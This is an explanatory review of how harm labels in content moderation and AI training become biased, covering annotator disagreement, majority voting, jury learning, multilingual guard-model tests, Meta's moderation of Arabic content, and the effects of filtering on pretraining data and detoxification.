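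This requires the group to share a judgement, but the annotators who rated reclaimed slurs agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. It also requires group members to be especially good at recognising harm to their own group. *Just a strange pic* (2025) found that image raters from different groups rated differently, but found no sign that this came from special sensitivity to depictions of their own identity. Many harms, such as those from bomb-making instructions, also have no targeted group.

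The remaining position is that harm differs between people, so any single label is a policy choice. The same diet advice may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another, and more careful labelling can't remove that difference. Researchers who want to preserve annotators' differences call their approach perspectivism. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, which may weight annotators unequally but still produces one label, from a strong version, which keeps the whole distribution of ratings.

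The choice can be written down. Let π_g(*x*) be the share of group *g* that text *x* harms, or that judges it harmful. Give each group a weight *w*_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and choose a threshold *t*. The label is "harmful" if

Σ *w*_g π_g(*x*) > *t*.

A majority vote is one such policy. It sets *t* at one half and weights each group by its share of the annotators, which usually reflects who signed up for the work. Label bias now means that the recorded labels depart from the declared policy more often for some groups than for others. The objection that the weights are unfair is a moral one, and measuring the labels more accurately can't answer it. A developer can also evade this definition by never declaring a policy, because nobody can then show a departure from it.

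Critics worry that perspectivism makes a racist annotator's rating just another perspective. I think the image study's two questions largely answer this worry, because an annotator's rating of their own reaction isn't evidence about anyone else's.

A white annotator who reports no distress at an anti-Black post may be describing their own reaction accurately, but the rating doesn't measure Black readers' distress. People setting a policy on harm to Black readers can therefore give the rating no weight, but they can't dismiss it as a mistake, as someone who believes each post has a true label would want to.

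### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Developers can ask annotators what they personally think, or ask them to apply a written rule. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call these descriptive and prescriptive annotation. They had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group gave their own view, another applied detailed guidelines, and the third, a control group, got only a short definition of hate speech.

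| | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines brought agreement between annotators close to the level researchers usually want, while a short definition did not improve it. Many datasets come with little more than a short definition, so their labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

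High agreement between annotators makes a label reliable but not necessarily valid. If a guideline classed every use of the n-word as hateful, annotators would agree almost perfectly and wrongly flag every friendly use. Röttger and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose which belief the guidelines express, and that this choice can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. When the rule is written down, outsiders can at least see the belief and object to it.

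Detailed rules still leave room for error. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), three people disagreed on about 30% of conversations when judging intent to commit non-violent crime. Three language models that had read the same definitions disagreed on about 8%. Agreement alone doesn't show whether the models followed the definitions better than the people did or shared the same misunderstandings.

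### How a majority vote erases a consistent minority

Suppose one annotator in five belongs to a certain community, and annotators label two phrases. The first is a coded threat against the community. All members recognise it, but only 10% of outsiders do. The second is a friendly expression that no member finds harmful, but that 80% of outsiders flag. A randomly chosen annotator flags the threat with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28%, and the friendly expression with probability 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

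| | Threat | Friendly phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Community members who flag it | 100% | 0% |
| Outsiders who flag it | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that a majority of 5 flags it | 14% | 75% |
| Chance that a majority of 25 flags it | 1% | 93% |

The community's members always agree with one another, but the vote usually goes against them on both phrases. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes this worse, because a larger panel's vote is more likely to match the pool's majority.

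How often real votes do this depends on who is in the pool. When Oesterling and colleagues compared groups' rules with the majority's in DICES, the groups closest to the majority were White raters, women, Generation Z and people with college degrees, each the largest group in its category. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, is therefore too general when it says majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective.

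### Would annotators from the affected group help?

In the example, letting only community members label the two phrases solves the problem because they all agree. Members of real communities don't all agree, and the evidence for this remedy is mixed. Aroyo and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which African American and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from people in neither group. The image panels also suggest that such annotators would catch some harm that others miss. But Black and white workers rated AAE alike, and the classifier trained on labels from feminist and anti-racism activists still flagged AAE users' tweets about twice as often.

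Choosing annotators for what they know or believe might work better. For over-flagged dialect, that means choosing people who understand the dialect, whatever their race. For anti-Black content, the correlations in *Annotators with Attitudes* suggest that screening for racist beliefs would change the labels more than matching annotators by race. But a company that screens annotators by their beliefs has partly chosen the answers in advance, and it needs to defend that choice openly. Hiring from the affected group has a different drawback, because the people targeted by abuse then have to read much more of it.

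Another remedy is to tell annotators more about the speaker. Annotators who were given this information flagged fewer AAE tweets and fewer slurs by in-group authors. But the filter needs the same information to classify new posts, and platforms seldom have it.

### Keeping every rating

A developer can record the share of annotators who flagged a text, such as 28%, instead of the majority's answer, and train a model to predict that share. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* cites a survey which found that these "soft labels" generally make a model's confidence match its accuracy better. They also preserve evidence of disagreement that is lost when only the majority's answer is recorded.

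They don't solve the problem with the two phrases above. The threat has a share of 28% and the friendly phrase 64%, so any threshold low enough to flag the threat also flags the friendly phrase. Keeping the ratings helps only if the dataset also records who gave them.

Small panels are a further obstacle. The standard error of a share near one half is about 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with 100. Röttger and colleagues say that representing a population's beliefs about each text takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators, which few projects can afford. Saakyan and colleagues tried using language models to save money. The models couldn't reliably predict how each cultural bloc would judge an item, but models trained on existing ratings were moderately good at finding the items on which blocs disagreed. A project could send those items to a larger and more varied panel.

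### Modelling each annotator

If a dataset records who gave each rating, a developer can train a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new text. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) did this with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. Its model combines a language model's representation of the comment with information about the annotator's groups and past ratings, much as a film service predicts what a subscriber will enjoy.

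An ordinary classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. Adding the annotators' groups, such as race, gender and politics, cut the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities cut it to 0.61. Most of the improvement therefore came from what was particular to each person, which is a reason not to treat one Black or conservative annotator as representative of all of them.

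The ordinary classifier was also much worse for some groups. Its error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for the individual model. This is good evidence that a single set of predictions fits some people's judgements better than others', although these errors measure disagreement with annotators, not harm.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest using such models differently, by adding the rules found only in an underrepresented group's model to the majority's, so that the combined model flags whatever either would flag. This would catch the coded threat, but it would not stop the friendly phrase from being flagged, because their rules can only make a text count as less safe. Adding more rules could harm AAE speakers, whose main problem is over-flagging.

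### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues use their predictions to let a developer choose whose judgement counts. The developer describes a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of races and political views. The software draws matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the 12 ratings. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median, so that one unusual jury doesn't determine the result. The developer can also vary the mix by subject, such as by including more women for a comment about women's rights.

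If each juror voted yes or no, a jury with seven of its 12 seats reserved for the community would label both phrases correctly every time. All seven community members would flag the threat, and at most five outsiders would flag the friendly phrase.

In the trial, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries, 16 of which the researchers could analyse. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's usual panels and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Their verdicts differed from an ordinary classifier's on about 14% of comments, mostly those on which annotators disagreed more.

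*The Consensus Trap* attributes that 14% to the change in who sat on the jury, but some verdicts may have changed because the juries used the new model while the comparison used an ordinary classifier. Running the new model with a jury that matched the original annotators would separate the two effects. The trial also didn't check whether the changed verdicts were better at identifying harm. It showed that the system represented the chosen jurors' opinions more accurately, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05.

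Someone still has to choose the jurors, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exclude a relevant group or pick racists. The predictions also depend on having enough annotators from each group, and only 54 of the 11,262 annotators in the test data were conservative Hispanic men. A company that selects jurors by sexuality or politics must store this information about its annotators, who could be harmed if it leaked. A platform might also use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. Gordon and colleagues propose that companies publish the make-up of their juries and let the public try different juries.

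## Which harms do the labels miss?

Labels miss some harm because its wording looks ordinary, or because too few people in the labelling process read the language. Other harm never reaches an annotator or moderator. Under-detection is harder to measure than over-flagging because people often notice and can complain when a platform removes their harmless posts, but there may be no record of the mistake when it leaves up a harmful one.

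### Harm in ordinary words

*Latent Hatred* (2021) defines implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues quote an example in *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a sentence claiming that people's worth depends on how much melanin their skin contains. The sentence contains no slur or swear word and names no group.

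Datasets tend to contain too little hate speech without slurs or profanity. These words are common in hate speech, so many dataset creators use them to find it, as *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes. Posts without the words are less likely to reach an annotator. A classifier then sees few examples of hate in ordinary words, and held-out labels from the same dataset hardly test whether it can detect them.

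Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, two from Google and one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. All five missed implicit hate, especially against LGBTQ people. They also over-flagged reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate), and they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate.

Grooming, coercion and scams are harder still, because the harm often lies in what someone does over a series of messages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, an October 2026 paper by Gabriel Sabadin, Nicola Harding and Sarah Kingston, describes a 2016 analysis of 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adult decoys. The groomers built trust with praise and small talk, and isolated the supposed child by asking for secrecy. Few of these messages would contain a word a filter could look for.

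Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a 13-year-old might receive from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. As with a reclaimed slur, the right label depends on who is speaking. Sabadin and colleagues know of no public dataset, in any language, that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams. Nearly all the measurements of missed harm therefore concern hate speech.

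### Languages with few moderators

Explicitly harmful speech can go unlabelled when moderators and filters don't understand its language. Internal documents described in MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) show that Facebook never flagged anti-Muslim hate speech broadcast by a Hindu nationalist group in India because it lacked moderators and filters with knowledge of Hindi and Bengali. Treating unflagged content as harmless would have mislabelled that speech.

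Platforms still staff moderation unevenly across languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators that six platforms reported under EU law with estimates of how much people post in each language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English. On the smaller platforms, millions of EU users had no moderator for their national language.

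Poor coverage can also cause over-flagging. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) cites both repeated failures to deal with ethnic hate speech in Swahili and the removal of Tamil news articles as dangerous speech.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested whether moderation systems can tell implicit hate from harmless sentences that resemble hate. They used test cases from HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the cases. The implicit hate set had 138 to 145 statements per language, none with slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The harmless set had 882 to 973 sentences per language, such as counter-speech that quotes hate, denials of hateful claims, neutral mentions of a group and swearing for emphasis.

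The study tested a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier and three guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion, and PolyGuard with 7 billion.

The main measure was AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random hateful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The word list and the annotators gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases flagged and the share of harmless cases not flagged. For yes-or-no answers, this equals AUC.

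| | Average of nine languages | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| PolyGuard | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Individual native-speaker annotators | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual annotators on the same cases. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where annotators had called 55% of the "harmless" cases hateful and so set a low standard.

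The larger guard models were much better than the small one in nine languages, barely better in Arabic and no better in Hindi. The large Qwen3Guard missed 9% to 24% of implicit hate in those nine languages, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. PolyGuard's developers trained it on 17 languages, including Arabic and Hindi, so a simple lack of coverage doesn't explain this. The Hindi cases are in Latin letters, as people often write Hindi online, so they may look different from much of the Hindi in the training data.

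Hindi also shows the danger of reporting only one kind of error. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, because they recognised little in Hindi and so flagged little overall. Someone who looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that the models treat Hindi speakers best.

Sabadin and Harding are founders and executives of Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour in online conversations, and Kingston advises the company. They acknowledge an interest in persuading the field to define harm by behaviour. They did not test any Tuteliq product and released their data and code.

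The guard models were also built for a different task, judging requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. The researchers instead gave them free-standing sentences and counted an "unsafe" verdict as a finding of hate. A sentence that quotes hate might reasonably count as unsafe under a model's own policy, so the high false-positive rates (57% to 69% for PolyGuard) are weak evidence of a fault. The mismatch explains the gap between languages less well, because it was the same for every language. The Arabic sentences aren't translations of the others and may be harder, but native annotators still reached 0.86.

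Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems "still decide largely on form", meaning on a message's words and not on what the message does. The comparison with annotators is not enough to support this conclusion, because it shows only that the systems make more mistakes than people do. A model could also make mistakes because it understands little Arabic.

### How big a gap appears by chance?

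Comparing the best- and worst-served languages has a statistical trap. Suppose a filter wrongly flags exactly 10% of harmless messages in each of ten languages, and a researcher tests it on 100 messages in each. The measured rates will vary by luck, with a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

The highest and lowest of ten such measurements differ by about 3.08 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 3 points, the expected gap is 3.08 × 3 = 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues get the same figure by simulation. The language that comes last will therefore look much worse served than the one that comes first, even though the filter treats them all alike.

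The gap grows with the number of languages, reaching 11.1 points for 20 languages. Adding test cases narrows it slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. With 400 messages in each of ten languages, the expected gap is still 4.6 points.

The bootstrap, a common way to put an interval around a result by resampling the data, works badly for the gap between the highest and lowest values. That gap can't be negative, so in the simulations the interval never included zero when the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the 95% intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

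A better check is to shuffle the results among the languages many times and measure the gaps this produces. Many test sentences came from the same template with different groups filled in, so Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole templates. For the large Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed hate between English and Hindi was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance. Without Hindi, the gap was 54.9 points, compared with 20.1. The failure in Arabic and Hindi is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The same model's gap in wrongly flagged sentences was 11.2 points, compared with an expected 11.6, so there is no evidence that it over-flags some of these languages more than others.

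Most tests need more cases than researchers might guess. If the error rate is 10% in most languages, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language whose error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference. Each language needs that many harmful cases and the same number of harmless ones.

### Do over-flagging and missed harm have the same cause?

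Sabadin and colleagues argue that judging harm by vocabulary causes both errors, and that the errors tend to affect the same communities. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) had already described implicit abuse and harmless uses of slurs as two parts of the same problem.

For a word list, the claim about the cause is almost true by definition. The list in the test had many more matching words in English than in Arabic. It flagged 53% of harmless English sentences and 4% of harmless Arabic ones. It missed 61% of implicit hate in English and all of it in Arabic. The list caught implicit hate mainly through words such as "gay" and "black", which also produced many of its false positives.

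Part of the claim holds for the learned systems. A model that can't separate harmful from harmless messages will make mistakes, and its threshold affects whether it flags more harmless messages or misses more harmful ones. The large Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard had the same average AUC in the nine languages, but Qwen3Guard flagged 28% of the harmless sentences and missed 14% of the hate, while PolyGuard flagged 62% and missed 3%. If a developer raises a filter's threshold to stop it over-flagging a dialect, the filter will therefore miss more harm in that dialect, so it makes sense to measure both errors together.

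But poor separation can have several causes, which need different remedies. A filter that reacts to slurs needs examples of slurs in friendly use, and one that can't process romanised Hindi needs more examples of it. Neither remedy would help with the message about keeping chats secret, because there the filter needs information about the sender.

The evidence that both errors fall on the same people is weaker. Most studies of over-flagging concern English dialects and identity groups, while most studies of missed harm concern other languages. The strongest evidence in the new test comes from PolyGuard in Arabic. It flagged 69% of harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language, and missed 16% of implicit hate, its second-highest rate after Hindi. The higher miss rate is probably a real difference, but the higher flagging rate may not be, because the whole spread in PolyGuard's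 over-flagging across languages (12.3 points) was no larger than chance would produce (12.6).

### Labels that depend on who looks

In that test, the researchers chose which sentences each system judged. On a real platform, a post usually gets a label only after a user reports it or a filter picks it out, much as a crime enters arrest data only if the police hear of it. Let *s* be the share of a group's harmful messages that anyone reviews, and *m* the share of those that reviewers wrongly pass. The full miss rate is then

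1 − *s*(1 − *m*).

If reviewers recognise 90% of the harm they see, they miss 55% of all harm in a language where they see half of it, and 91% in a language where they see a tenth. An audit of their decisions would find them equally accurate in both languages.

Some posts get reviewed because users report them, and users don't report all abuse equally. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online*, Enock, Margetts and Bright (2025) ran five experiments in which Americans read mock comments and flagged those they would normally report. In the first, 316 Democrats and Republicans read comments such as "Hang all Republican supporters", with the party varied at random. Across the five experiments, participants flagged about half of the abusive comments and were 17% to 63% more likely to flag abuse aimed at their own side.

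A bias like this disadvantages small groups even if every group is equally biased. Suppose everyone sees the same posts, and people are 63% more likely to report abuse of their own group. Abuse of a group that makes up 90% of users would then draw 47% more reports than equally bad abuse of the other 10%. If people were only 17% more likely to report abuse of their own group, the gap would be 13%. These estimates are rough because the experiments concerned politics, vaccination, climate change and abortion, and bias between ethnic or religious groups could be larger or smaller. Participants had also just read instructions to flag comments, whereas in a 2023 survey cited by Enock and colleagues, only 20% of British internet users had reported the last harmful content they saw.

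User reports can also be malicious. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes research on organised campaigns to report sex workers and LGBTQ people. If a platform treats many reports as a sign of harm, the victims of such a campaign are labelled "harmful".

Since changing its rules in January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has relied more on user reports before acting on less severe violations, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025).

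### Removals, prevalence and press reports

Enforcement records count what a platform removed, which depends on how thoroughly it searched. In the second quarter of 2020, the number of hateful posts found on Facebook doubled, and the number on Instagram rose from about 808,000 to 3.3 million. AdExchanger reported that a company executive attributed this largely to better automated detection. Five years later, Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in a quarter, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. By then, Meta had cut back its automatic searches for less serious violations. Because detection changed in both cases, neither change in the counts is good evidence of how much hate people posted.

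Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that involve a violation, by having reviewers label a sample. This is a much better measure because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting the content, but it still depends on how reviewers label it. In late 2025, measured prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes most of the rise to better reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples.

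By mid-2026, Meta reported that about 91% of its removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). This measure, called enforcement precision, does not count the harmful content that Meta missed. Precision could also be much lower in one language than these worldwide averages.

Databases of AI incidents that editors build from press coverage have the same weakness as arrest data. A harm becomes an entry only if someone connects it to an AI system, a journalist publishes the story, and an editor finds it. The databases are therefore likely to miss harms to people whom foreign journalists rarely cover and harms reported in languages the editors don't read. The entries can show that a kind of harm happens, but their counts can't rank countries or groups by risk. If the press covers one incident in 20 in one country and one in 200 in another,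 the same number of incidents would produce ten times as many entries for the first.

### Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew

The best-documented case of unequal scrutiny is Meta's moderation during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which published it in September 2022. Planning for the review had already begun when the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, recommended an independent check for bias in September 2021. BSR examined internal data and individual cases and interviewed staff and users.

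It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per speaker in the region. The opposite error, leaving violations up, was more common in Hebrew, though both errors occurred in both languages.

A large part of the explanation was that Meta had a classifier to search for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. The classifier could both find more real violations in Arabic and make more mistakes. Meta had also lost Hebrew-language moderators just before the crisis. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, partly because Meta had trained it on the decisions of reviewers who may not have understood the dialect. In one case, a contractor working from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade added "#AlAqsa" to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam,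 from search results.

Some of the disparity came from the written policy. Meta banned praise of organisations it designated as dangerous, a list based partly on American terrorism lists. Hamas was one of these organisations, but it also governed Gaza, and the policy had no exception for praising what such a group did in government. A moderator who applied the rule correctly could therefore still remove ordinary political speech by Palestinians.

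BSR found no intentional bias but concluded that Meta's policies and practices had unintentionally affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. The review gives good evidence of how the errors arose but not of how common they were, because BSR published no error rates and nobody had data on how much content in each language really broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted more about the conflict, they could have had more posts wrongly removed per person even if moderation was equally accurate across languages. BSR acknowledged the missing data and said that missed violations were harder to measure than wrong removals.

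Meta acted on most of the advice. Meta (2023) reported that its Hebrew classifier was complete. But according to the Middle East Institute, a think tank, the company admitted internally after the attacks of 7 October 2023 that it hadn't been using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data. In December 2023 Human Rights Watch (2023) documented further removals of peaceful posts supporting Palestinians. Since November 2024, Meta has sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to know the dialect. Meta (2025) says it expects fewer errors as a result but gives no figures.

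In the same update, Meta dropped a recommendation that would have helped outsiders measure missed harm. BSR had asked Meta to record which groups hateful posts attack, because without this data it couldn't tell whether antisemitic content had increased in May 2021. Meta cited limited resources and other priorities.

### The word "shaheed"

The Arabic word "shaheed" is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for accident victims and for soldiers and civilians killed in war, and some families use it as a name. Meta removed any post that used the word for someone on its list of dangerous individuals, treating it as praise even in news reports and condemnations.

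The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"*, published in March 2024, states that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on Meta's platforms. Meta accepted that it had been removing speech that posed no risk of harm, particularly speech by Arabic speakers. The rule gave a harmless news report and a tribute to a terrorist the same label, so retraining moderators couldn't have fixed the problem.

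The Board advised Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to an event on Meta's list, such as a terrorist attack. Meta tested this rule on a sample of real posts and agreed to adopt it in July 2024, after finding that the three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech too much, according to its *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024).

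Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* (2025) reports that the daily number of posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change. This suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of speech, although events in the news could also have increased use of the word. The figure doesn't show how many of the additional posts were harmless. The Board had also asked Meta to publish the accuracy of its classifiers for this policy in a form comparable across languages, but Meta declined.

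## What do biased labels do to models trained on them?

A wrong label on a platform usually affects a single post, but one used to train a language model can affect how the model handles a whole dialect or subject. Developers start with an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web, and filter it, partly to remove harmful material. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in that text. Some developers then detoxify the model by pushing it away from text that a toxicity classifier scores highly. Later, developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Biased judgements can enter at every stage, but researchers have measured their effects much better at some stages than at others.

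### Filtering the pretraining text

Google researchers built the C4 corpus from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They discarded every page that contained any word on a list of "bad" words, in effect labelling the whole page harmful because of one word. The list was originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting those words.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version built without the list. They grouped 100,000 of the discarded pages by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. In a small sample, 36% of the discarded pages that mentioned "gay" and 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" were not offensive or sexual. Most of the sampled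 pages were offensive or sexual, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

It removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classified as AAE, compared with 6.2% of white-aligned pages. That model, the 2016 one from the Twitter studies, works badly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of AAE checked some of its classifications in C4. They recognised features of AAE in 45% of the texts that the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The 42% is therefore a share of the pages that the model classified as AAE, most of which probably aren't AAE.

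Grammar gives some independent support. Deas and colleagues used a separate tool to look for 17 constructions, such as the missing "is" in "he at home", and found that the word list made all of them rarer.

They also used the dialect model to estimate how much AAE remains in 12 widely used corpora, and found it in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents. In C4, the word list cut the share from 0.11% to 0.07%, so AAE was already scarce before filtering. Native speakers judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these looked machine-written, and others came from company accounts imitating the dialect to sell things.

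Newer filters use trained classifiers instead of word lists. Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages, and 13 gave lower scores to pages classified as AAE than to white-aligned ones. This result has the same weakness as the 42% figure, because the pages classified as AAE came from the 80%-and-above range, where native speakers recognised AAE in fewer than a third of C4 texts.

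In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) counted mentions of named people in Common Crawl instead of using dialect models. The table shows the share of mentions that four of their seven filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| Toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Quality filter (similarity to Wikipedia) | 15.1% | 12.7% |
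| Quality filter (similarity to pages shared on Reddit) | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The harm filters removed women more often, and the quality filters removed men more often. The same was true of people from postcolonial countries. Some of the harm filters' gap reflects content they were meant to remove, since the most common occupation among the Western women they removed was pornographic actor. The quality filters had a far larger effect on who appears in the data, although they are not safety labels. They were also poor at removing harmful text. The stricter one kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged.

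Some of the damage blamed on toxicity labels may therefore come from quality scores. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, offers weak evidence of this. A small model trained on Dolma predicted slang terms better when Dolma's quality filter scored their example sentences highly, while toxicity scores made no significant difference. But well-formed sentences are easier to predict anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that the filter caused the poorer predictions.

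*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters with three guard models. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%. These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary web text, because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. This isn't the filters' usual error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

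None of these audits measured what a model loses when the text is removed. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) offers indirect evidence that standard English is a poor substitute for it. Yang calculated how AAE and standard English versions of the same problems would each change a model's parameters during pretraining. The changes from the two versions differed more in direction than the changes from two unrelated documents in standard English. A model trained on a subject in standard English may therefore learn little about handling it in AAE.

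### Women in DALL-E 2's training data

OpenAI encountered a similar problem when it used classifiers to remove sexual and violent images from the training data for DALL-E 2, an image generator. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reports that the filters cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, and that a model trained on the filtered data produced fewer images of women.

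OpenAI suggested two explanations. Women may appear in sexualised pictures more often than men, or the classifiers may wrongly flag harmless pictures of women. Only the second is label bias. If the first is true, even a perfect filter would reduce the share of women.

The company's remedy worked in either case. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset. If the classifier gives a probability *q* that an image is from the unfiltered one, and the two samples are the same size, the image gets the weight

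*w* = *q* / (1 − *q*).

Images of the kinds that the filter removed more often get larger weights, so each remaining one counts for more in training. If 86 of every 100 pictures of women and 94 of every 100 pictures of men pass the filter, weights of about 1.16 and 1.06 restore the original balance. After reweighting, the frequencies of the two words were within about 1% of their original levels. But the method can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely, and it doesn't identify which removals were mistakes.

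### Detoxification

Early detoxification methods relied directly on toxicity labels that were biased against AAE. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four of these methods on GPT-2, an early language model. One continued the model's training on comments labelled non-toxic. Two, PPLM and GeDi, used a second model to steer the choice of words. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic.

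The researchers measured the damage with perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *n* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(word | earlier words)),

so a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words each time. PPLM multiplied the perplexity of harmless white-aligned tweets by 2.1, and that of harmless tweets mentioning minority identities by 4.3.

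Xu and colleagues tested models on AAE tweets and white-aligned versions with the same meaning. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for the AAE versions. Under the strongest GeDi setting it was almost 400 times as high, though a model steered that hard is barely usable in any dialect. When crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's own, the detoxified models did worse when the prompt was in AAE, especially at staying on topic.

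Xu and colleagues blame the labels, which associate AAE and minority identities with toxicity. This is plausible, since all four methods used the same labelled comments. But they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels, and some of the damage came from training the models on online comments and then applying them to tweets.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the pretraining text instead. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, then others on C4 without the documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. Filtering made prediction worse for all kinds of text, most of all for AAE tweets and text about marginalised groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, but filtering created a gap between the two.

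Human raters found the filtered models less toxic, but the filtering also made Perspective a worse measure of the toxicity that remained. When Perspective still scored a strongly detoxified model's output as very likely toxic, the raters usually judged it harmless. Among the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept optimising the score at that point could be removing mostly harmless text, including many mentions of gay people.

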